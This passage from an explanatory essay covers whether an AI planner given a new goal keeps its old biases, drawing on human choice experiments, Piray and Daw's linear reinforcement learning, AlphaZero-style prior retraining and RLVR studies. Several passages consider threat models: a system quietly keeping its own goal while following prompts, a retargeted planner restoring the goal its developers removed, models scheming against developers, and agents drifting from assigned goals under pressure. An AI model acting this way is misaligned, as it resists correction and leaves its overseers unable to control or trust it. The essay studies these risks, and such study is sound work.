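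The dinner experiments rely on people's own ratings, and nobody knows which dishes people could have thought of but didn't. Morris and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled version with the months of the year. They randomly assigned each month a value between 1 and 12 points, and participants learned the values by choosing between pairs of months 132 times. The researchers then asked them to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet (May is the best answer), and stressed that the old points no longer mattered.

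The old points still affected which months people considered. The odds that a 12-point month came to mind were about 40% higher than the odds for a 1-point month in the first experiment of this kind, and about 25% higher in a repeat. These figures are rough because the very worst months also came to mind more often than middling ones. The old points had no detectable effect on which month people chose from those they considered.

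This effect is much weaker than in the emerald example, where 90% of the plans were diamond plans, and it doesn't always appear. When people learned losses of 1 to 12 points instead of gains, there was no clear tendency for the months with smaller losses to come to mind.

#### Looking for the worst

A new goal that reverses the old one is the hardest test for a proposer. Morris and colleagues asked some people which dinner they would most like someone to cook for them, and asked others which they would least like. People asked for the dinner they would least like were over six times as likely to think of a dish they liked as people asked for the one they would most like were to think of a dish they disliked.

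Part of this gap could arise because people know more dishes they like than dishes they don't. This doesn't apply to the months, since half of them were good and half bad. When people tried to remember the worst month, good months came to mind more often than bad months did when people tried to remember the best, with odds about 65% higher. The researchers collected these data in two batches, only one of which gave a significant result on its own, and they call the finding preliminary.

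In both experiments, people with the reversed goal chose just as well among the options they had thought of. The old values led them to waste some attention on poor candidates, but not to choose a favourite dish when asked for the worst.

### Old winners at new prices

In *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025) changed people's goals repeatedly within one game. On each turn, 38 participants chose one of four cities and sold its gems at the current prices. Each city contained fixed numbers of three kinds of gem. Some prices were negative, so a large haul could lose money. During training, the same two cities were always the best choices. Then new prices made the other two cities best, and participants had to choose without seeing the results.

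People chose one of the two plans that had worked before on 69% of these turns, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they did, they picked the better of the two for the new prices 93% of the time. Most people seem to have considered only those two plans and judged them by the new goal.

This is less surprising given the payoffs. The table follows from the published prices and gem numbers. In it, Sydney and Tokyo stand for the two old winners.

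| New prices of the three gems | Sydney | Tokyo | New York | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, −1 | 80 | −100 | −90 | 90 |
| −1, 1, 1 | 40 | 160 | 180 | 50 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 180 | −120 | 200 | 30 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 60 | 240 | −20 | 250 |

Always choosing the best city would average 180, and always choosing the better old winner would average 165. Participants who ignored New York and London therefore lost only 10 to 20 per turn, whereas those who picked the wrong old winner lost at least 120. Participants averaged 147, well above the 77 expected from choosing at random. They avoided picking the wrong old winner but ignored New York and London, and the experiment can't show whether they would have kept ignoring those cities if they had lost 100 per turn by doing so.

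Poor memory may also be part of the explanation. People who remembered the gems in the other two cities less accurately chose the better old winner more often. Some participants may therefore have left out New York because they didn't know what was there, not because it failed to come to mind. These participants would resemble agents whose learned world models are least accurate in places they seldom visited under the old goal.

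Brain scans give some support to the idea that old winners came to mind first. A classifier applied to activity in a region that processes visual information gave the better old winner a probability of 28%, compared with 25% by chance, and gave the best new city a lower probability. Some of this signal remained when the researchers left out turns on which the participant chose that old winner. But only about half the participants fully matched the predicted pattern of choices, and the others seem to have used different strategies for some of the new prices.

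### Planning around a default

In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, Piray and Daw (2021) propose a single mechanism to explain why people adapt quickly to new goals and also fall back on old habits.

The best first move depends on the best later moves, and all of them depend on the goal, so a planner with a new goal normally has to work everything out again. It could save time by storing where it usually ends up from each place, but that information depends on its old behaviour. The same flaw kept the two-step planner from adapting when its reward changed.

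Piray and Daw's planner instead starts from a default policy, a set of probabilities for the moves available in each place. It maximises reward minus a charge for departing from those probabilities, which is the same kind of penalty that can turn a prior into a hidden reward. The charge makes the planning problem much easier, because the value $v$ of each place now follows from

$$e^{v}=MP\,e^{r}.$$

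Here $r$ lists the reward at each possible goal, $P$ gives the chance of stepping straight from each place to each goal, and $M$ measures how close the places are to each other under the default policy. Working out $M$ takes most of the computation, but $M$ doesn't depend on the rewards, so when they change, the planner only has to put in a new $r$ and multiply. In a simulated maze of 10 by 10 squares, a planner with an even default policy found the shortest path between every pair of squares while reusing the same $M$.

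A small example shows how an uneven default can make planning worse. Suppose a corridor has a left door and a right door, each leading to a room with two boxes. One of the four boxes contains food worth 3 and the others are empty. The default is to open either box in a room with equal probability, so $e^v$ for the room with food is the average of $e^3$ and 1, or about 10.5. For the other room it is 1. With an even default for the doors, the planner picks the room with food $10.5/11.5$, or 91%, of the time. The table compares this with a planner that has fetched food from the left room for so long that its default is to take the left door 90% of the time.

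| Where the food is now | Correct door, even default | Correct door, trained default |
|---|---|---|
| Left room | 91% | 99% |
| Right room | 91% | 54% |
| Right room, but worth 6 | 99.5% | 96% |

The old training helps if the new goal is in the same direction as the old one and hurts if it isn't, although a large enough reward mostly offsets the harm. Piray and Daw found the same pattern in a simulation with four rooms. After 1,000 practice runs, the trained default helped when the goal moved within its room. When the goal moved to another room, the planner tended to go into the old goal's room first, which made its route longer.

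They use the same idea to explain the Stroop effect, in which people asked to name the ink colour of a printed colour word often read the word instead. People make fewer of these mistakes when correct answers earn them money, as the last row of the table would suggest. The theory also covers rats that learned to associate a signal with a certain food. When the signal appeared, they favoured the lever that delivered this food, even after eating their fill of it.

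These are simulations that match known behaviour, so they don't show that brains calculate $M$. Piray and Daw also point out that a learner with no world model would show the same biases if it were subject to the same penalty.

### Habits of thought

In experiments by Morris and colleagues, people given a new task immediately chose by its standards, but their old values still influenced which options they thought of. The mind's plan generator and grader therefore responded differently to the change, although Turner argued that they can't be treated as separate parts that someone could swap. The result supports Turner's claim that the generator doesn't change just because the grader does. It fits less well with the idea that a shard both proposes plans and favors them during the decision, since the old values had little or no visible effect on the final choice.

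It also isn't clear that anything in these experiments counts as a motive. Morris and colleagues call the bias a "habit of thought". They think people store an average of how well each option has turned out, which doesn't account for whatever is special about the present situation. People relying on a stored average would keep thinking of February even if its points had moved to March. None of these experiments included such a switch, but researchers could test this by announcing one just before the third-letter task. If March then came to mind more often, people's proposals would still be tracking the old points, not just the months that used to earn them.

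The experimenters also didn't change what the participants ultimately wanted. Participants presumably took on the third-letter task for the same reasons as the first task, such as earning a bonus. In Wentworth's terms, the experimenters gave an inner call a new goal but didn't change the outermost call. The results therefore can't show whether editing an adult's brain could retarget that person.

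Trained networks may not work like this. The Sokoban network uses the same weights to extend paths and to prune them, so it may have no separate stage at which a new goal could correct its proposals. People also consider unusually few options. Participants in the experiments by Morris and colleagues typically reported two to four, and more when they had more time. A machine that considered thousands could overcome a bias as weak as the one in the months task almost immediately.

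There is still reason to expect something similar in any planner that has to save effort. Morris and colleagues simulated a planner with 1,000 possible actions, in which evaluating an action took 1 unit of time and carrying one out took 25. With 1,025 units, it could evaluate every action and act once, or act 41 times without evaluating anything. When the stored values correlated at 0.25 to 0.75 with the current ones, the planner earned the most by evaluating only the 2 to 12 actions with the best stored values. A new goal could push the correlation below that range. At zero, choosing candidates by their stored values would be no better than choosing them at random, and if the new goal reversed the old one, it would be worse.

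## Whether a planner given a new goal would replace its old heuristics

People given a new task corrected for their old values when choosing among options, but those values still partly influenced which options they thought of. A planner might go further and correct the heuristics that suggest its options. Thane Ruthenis expects a capable planner to do this by studying its own heuristics. Developers could also keep training the system after they change its goal, so that the part that proposes plans learns from whatever the search finds.

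### A planner that studies its own habits

Ruthenis thinks a planner can use heuristics without being made of them. In an exchange with Turner, Ruthenis described the planner as a fairly simple algorithm that draws on explicit knowledge in the world model and works in roughly the same way for any goal. It relies on shortcuts for small decisions, such as whether to get ice cream, but for important ones it works out the consequences in detail and ignores vague feelings unless they have a better record than its own predictions.

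Most heuristics don't start out as explicit knowledge, though. In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis imagines a system whose heuristics each respond to some part of the world model and recommend an action. Training kept them because they tended to bring reward, but the system doesn't represent that reason anywhere. A planner that simply ignored them would lose much of what the system had learned. Ruthenis expects training to make the planner good at reverse-engineering them, in roughly these steps:

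1. The planner records when a heuristic fires, and which others fire with it or suppress it.
2. It imagines various situations and checks what the heuristic recommends in each.
3. It writes a description of the rule into the world model.
4. It looks for an outcome that the rule reliably produces, and treats that outcome as the rule's goal.

Ruthenis gives the example of someone camping in a forest who feels alarmed by crunching sounds at night. Once they know this rule, they can avoid camping by a noisy waterfall, or teach the rule to a child. If they also know that its goal is to avoid an ambush, they can watch for strange smells and moving grass too. If they are sure a forest has no predators, they will still feel the alarm but can dismiss it.

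The second step is much like the test for telling a motive from a habit, except that the system runs it on itself. The grocery assistant could imagine a shop 20 minutes away where food is free, notice that it would never propose going there, and infer that it has a 15-minute limit. Since its job is now to save money, it could count that limit as a loss of $9 a week and start ignoring it.

### Which goal would guide the examination

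Turner liked parts of this account but didn't see why heuristics would lose control to the planner. He thought planning probably develops because heuristics use it, and he expected general shards to keep driving it. He also doubted that people set their feelings aside when the stakes are high, since "people panic all the time". Ruthenis meant important decisions made without time pressure.

Turner then asked what it would mean for a planner to decide how hard to optimise. Ruthenis answered that the planner sets a standard for an acceptable plan, including how likely it is to succeed, and treats mental effort as a drawback. The assistant may therefore never find a reason to examine its own 15-minute rule, because it can't know that the rule costs $9 a week until it has done so.

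Heuristics could also interfere with the examination. *Value Formation* says they can change the problem a planner works on, steer it away from certain plans, or override its decision. Fear can prune plans, since someone afraid of a thing may avoid even thinking about plans that involve it. Some heuristics might block the examination itself, such as a refusal to follow any line of thought that ends in hating one's friends. Ruthenis expects heuristics with this power to disproportionately influence the values the system ends up with. They would also be the hardest to remove after a goal swap.

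In Ruthenis's account, the planner studies its heuristics partly to work out what it should aim for. If it finds many heuristics for winning at chess, it could reasonably conclude that it values winning. Ruthenis considered whether a minor heuristic, such as one for folding blankets, should count only as a skill, but decided that every heuristic should have at least some influence on what the planner concludes it values.

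Suppose the retargeted grocery assistant reasoned like this. It would find a preference for nearby shops, a rule against long drives and perhaps a dislike of queues, and conclude that it exists to save time. It would then have recovered the goal that the company had tried to remove, and might also have made that goal more flexible. The 15-minute rule doesn't cover a neighbour's offer to collect the order, but an assistant that had adopted "save time" as an explicit goal would accept the offer. Ruthenis describes something similar in a vain man who grew up loving silk pillows and expensive cars, realised that what he valued was status, and would now happily swap them for yachts and champagne.

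A planner that examines its old heuristics after being given a new goal could remove the old goal they carry or restore it. If the new goal is fixed and the planner treats its heuristics as tools, it will drop the ones that don't help. But if it treats them as evidence about what its goal should be, it may return to the old one. Anyone retargeting such a system would have to change how it arrives at goals as well as its current goal.

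Turner complained that he couldn't think of concrete cases of some steps in *Value Formation*'s toy model. He also distrusted its reliance on what training would favour. Ruthenis replied that a collection of shards might never choose to merge into one goal, but that training could build in the tendency to do so. In a network with frozen weights, the original heuristics would stay in place whatever the outcome of examining them. Ruthenis thinks this would help a very capable system correct its mistakes, because it could always start again from the originals. But the evidence for an old goal would also remain if someone tried to remove that goal.

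### Training the proposer on search results

Developers can correct a proposer without the system examining itself, as they already do in programs like AlphaZero. After a search, training moves the network's prior probability for each action toward the share of visits that action received. The next search starts from the new prior, and the process repeats.

In the earlier case with two actions, the better action's share of visits was the square root of its prior when the penalty for leaving the prior equalled the gap in value. If training copies those shares exactly, each round replaces the prior $p$ with $\sqrt p$. After $n$ rounds, a prior that started at $p_0$ is

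$$p_n=p_0^{\,1/2^n}.$$

| Rounds of search and training | Prior starts at 0.01 | Prior starts at one in a million | Prior starts at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0 |

Retraining the prior is much faster than searching harder with the old one. A single search with the old prior needed about 15,300 simulations to give the better action 90% of the visits. Six rounds of retraining with about 150 simulations each are enough, or roughly 900 in total, plus the computation used for training. A prior of zero stays at zero, so someone has to soften a hard pruning rule before the process can start.

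The calculation depends on the search being strong enough. If the better action is ahead by 0.01 instead of 0.1, a search of 150 simulations raises its share only from 1% to 1.1%, and the share takes about 45 rounds to reach half. A search also can't make a fraction of a visit. With a prior of one in a million, the better action's calculated share in the first round is 0.001, which is less than one visit out of 150. A real search would probably not visit it at all, and training would then push its prior toward zero.

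The value estimates also have to be accurate. If the network wrongly values the better action 0.1 below the other one, the better action's prior falls from 1% to 0.5% in the first round, to 0.25% in the second, and keeps halving. Hamrick and colleagues suspected that value estimates are least accurate for actions with low priors, so retraining a planner on a new goal could easily strengthen the bias it was supposed to remove.

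Training also has to continue after the swap. If developers freeze the weights, the assistant starts every search from the same prior, however often it has found the warehouse. Even continued training corrects the proposer only in the situations it covers. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports that a language model can learn the intended strategy for the tasks it practises and still fall back on a brittle one in unfamiliar tasks. An assistant that has learned to consider distant shops for groceries might still ignore them when asked to buy a bicycle.

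Retraining after the swap brings back some of the worry about training that led Wentworth to propose setting goals by hand. Training is easier here, though, because an engineer has already set the goal and only the proposer has to be adjusted to it.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

The best evidence on retraining a proposer comes from language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The pretrained model corresponds to the proposer, and its probabilities for different answers are the prior. The comparison with retargeting is loose, because pretraining only taught the model to predict text, a goal that doesn't favour any particular kind of wrong answer. But RLVR shows how far training can move a proposer from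 where it started.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that it mostly makes the model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They compared how often a model solves a problem on one attempt with how often it succeeds at least once in many attempts. These are their results for a model with 7 billion parameters on the mathematics problems it trained on:

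| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On similar problems that weren't in the training data, the first figure rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and the second fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Yue and colleagues also compared the problems that a pretrained model and its trained counterpart could solve. Of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, the pretrained model solved 23 given enough attempts. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others. On a set of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved 19 of those.

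Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When the researchers read the pretrained model's solutions to 25 easier problems that it rarely got right, they found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them. They argue that the prior determines what the model tries. Answers far from the prior are usually nonsense, so training penalizes them and keeps the model close to what it would have written before training.

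#### When every attempt fails

A common training method, GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem. It scores attempt $i$ by

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar r$ is the average over the group and $\sigma$ is their spread. (In practice, a tiny constant keeps the denominator from being zero.) If every attempt fails, every score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model then learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from. This is the counterpart of a prior of zero, except that here the true probability may only be too low to show up.

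One remedy is to reward partial success. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented programming puzzles with their own syntax, so that the model couldn't have seen solutions during pretraining. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of one family of puzzles in 128 attempts, and ordinary pass-or-fail training didn't help. The researchers then gave credit for each test a program passed. After this warm-up, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. They switched back to pass-or-fail training, and the success rate barely changed for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

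This is strong evidence that training can teach a proposer to find solutions well beyond those anyone could have sampled from it before. The trained models also did well on harder versions of their problems and on new combinations of familiar skills, but they still did poorly on problems that needed a different kind of approach. Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, a method that trains for longer and improved models on puzzles the starting model did badly on. But longer training isn't enough by itself, since the models Yue and colleagues studied lost solutions as training went on.

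Cai and colleagues instead supplied a few worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved very rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the new ability presumably came from the teacher.

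*Select and Improve* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning sometimes needs examples to build on. Models that had seen examples of two linked problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve chains of three to five, but models that had learned only the separate skills didn't improve. According to the paper, this conflicts with earlier work in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills.

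#### Why the model loses solutions

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation for the falling column in the table. Training usually makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated chance of success is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

$$1-\left(\tfrac78\right)^{256}\approx 1.$$

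More training on that problem can't raise this figure, but it narrows the range of answers the model gives. In the researchers' experiments, some problems that the pretrained model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more became unsolvable, so the total fell despite these gains. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, the share solved within 256 attempts rose above the pretrained model's on difficult tests. This could work without any correct answers because their method, unlike GRPO, makes wrong answers less likely even when every attempt is wrong, which leaves more probability for other answers.

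A refined version of the method raised the share of 2025 competition problems solved within 256 attempts from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The competition has 30 problems, so the gain is three problems. On three larger sets, the refined method matched the pretrained model or beat it by less than half a percentage point.

These losses matter for retargeting because a proposer trained heavily for one goal may be a worse starting point for the next. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the last three-quarters of training raised first-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut success within 256 attempts from 75.2% to 70.6%. A company that expected to change its assistant's goal again would probably benefit from stopping training early.

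#### Where the debate stands

Recent work still supports much of what Yue and colleagues found. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training, but the pretrained model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. The study also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning, on top of a much larger improvement in answer formatting. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes a model's outputs without reshaping how it internally represents arithmetic errors. However, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features related to reasoning that seem to develop from nothing during training.

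Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of a proposer has to change. They had a pretrained model answer 120 competition problems, but substituted the trained model's first choice of token wherever it differed from the pretrained model's, which happened at about 4% of tokens. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the pretrained model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, produced about a third of the full gain.

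The mixture also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so it kept more of the pretrained model's variety. A biased proposer may therefore need correcting at only a few points. However, each correction affects everything the model writes afterwards, and the mixture's answers were nearly twice as long as the pretrained model's. Finding the points to correct in this experiment required a trained model for comparison, which someone who has just changed a system's goal wouldn't have.

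Zhang and colleagues say it is still an open question whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities, though the two sides partly agree. Ordinary pass-or-fail training mostly makes existing solutions more likely, and new ones tend to appear when developers find a way for the model to learn from problems it always fails. They still disagree about what counts as new. If a solution has a probability of one in 10,000, there is only a 2.5% chance of seeing it in 256 attempts, so not finding it doesn't prove that the model couldn't already produce it. This disagreement matters less for retargeting. If training raises the probability of a trip to the warehouse from one in 10,000 to one half, it has repaired the proposer, whether or not the trip counts as new.

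Most of these models have fewer than 10 billion parameters and the largest have 32 billion, so the results may not carry over to the biggest systems. None of the experiments tested what remains of a goal learned through reinforcement learning after it is replaced with a conflicting one.

### Changing the goal in the prompt

People routinely change the goals of language models by typing a different request. Ruthenis raised this after OpenAI released its o-series, models that reason at length before answering. These models seemed to get much of their ability from trying many lines of thought, although Shah had argued that search was too inefficient for training to favour it. Ruthenis thought such a system would be easy to retarget by changing one compact element, either the prompt or whatever evaluates the results.

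Shah agreed that near-future systems would be retargetable in that sense, and added that any chatbot already was. But he saw a big difference between a system that gets better results by thinking longer and one with an explicit internal goal that someone could replace. He seriously doubted that the first transformative AI systems would have such a goal.

If changing the prompt still works for superintelligent systems, Shah would say that alignment turned out not to be a problem. That would mean systems had never started scheming against their developers or exploiting systematic mistakes in their supervision. He considers this plausible. But when he discusses proposals like Wentworth's, he assumes there is a problem to solve, meaning that a system's real goal might differ from the one in its prompt.

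A prompt works because developers reward a chatbot during training for following a wide variety of requests, so the parts that suggest what to do learn to take the request into account. If the grocery company had trained its assistant on requests to save time, money or fuel, "save money" would change which shops it proposes. An assistant trained only on "save time" might ignore "save money", much as a puzzle solver trained on one goal could ignore its goal input.

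| How someone changes the goal | What receives the new goal | Effect on the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| A new prompt | The whole model | Proposes plans for the new goal, if training included varied goals |
| A new outside evaluator | The final choice between answers | None, unless the prompt changes too |
| An edit to an internal target | The edited part and whatever depends on it | None, unless the proposer uses that target as an input |
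| Further training on a new target | All the weights that training can change | Gradually shifts toward plans that score well |

A model can drift from a goal even after accepting it. In a 2025 technical report, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave agents in a simulated stock-trading task a goal in the system prompt, then exposed them to pressure toward competing objectives. Every model drifted to some extent, although the best one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional software around it, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with the models' growing tendency to continue patterns as the record of the task got longer.

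That experiment tested whether an agent keeps an assigned goal under pressure, which isn't quite the same as whether it keeps an old goal after being given a new one. But the pattern-matching suggests how an agent might keep serving an earlier goal after someone changes its instructions. Its context still contains many actions that served the earlier goal, and those make similar actions more likely. The Qwen-3 models went back to their original rhyme in much the same way, with the first line still in context. If this is the cause, clearing the context and restarting with only the new instructions should stop the behavior, but it wouldn't remove a bias in the weights.

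Changing a model's task with a new prompt also doesn't show why the model follows prompts. In Wentworth's terms, the prompt might set only the goal of an inner call, while the outermost call keeps whatever goal training gave it. A system with its own goal could follow every request as long as doing so served that goal. Being able to change a model's task by prompting is therefore weak evidence that someone could change its underlying goal by editing the network.

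If training on varied requests has taught the proposer to respond to some internal representation of the current goal, editing that representation might also change the plans it proposes. Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved a bit like this when researchers activated the feature for "green" and the model rewrote the whole line to lead up to that word. Researchers could test the idea on the grocery assistant by giving it the goal of saving money, once through the prompt and once through an edit, and comparing the shops it proposes before it scores any of them. If the warehouse appears only after the prompt, the edit has not given the proposer the new goal.
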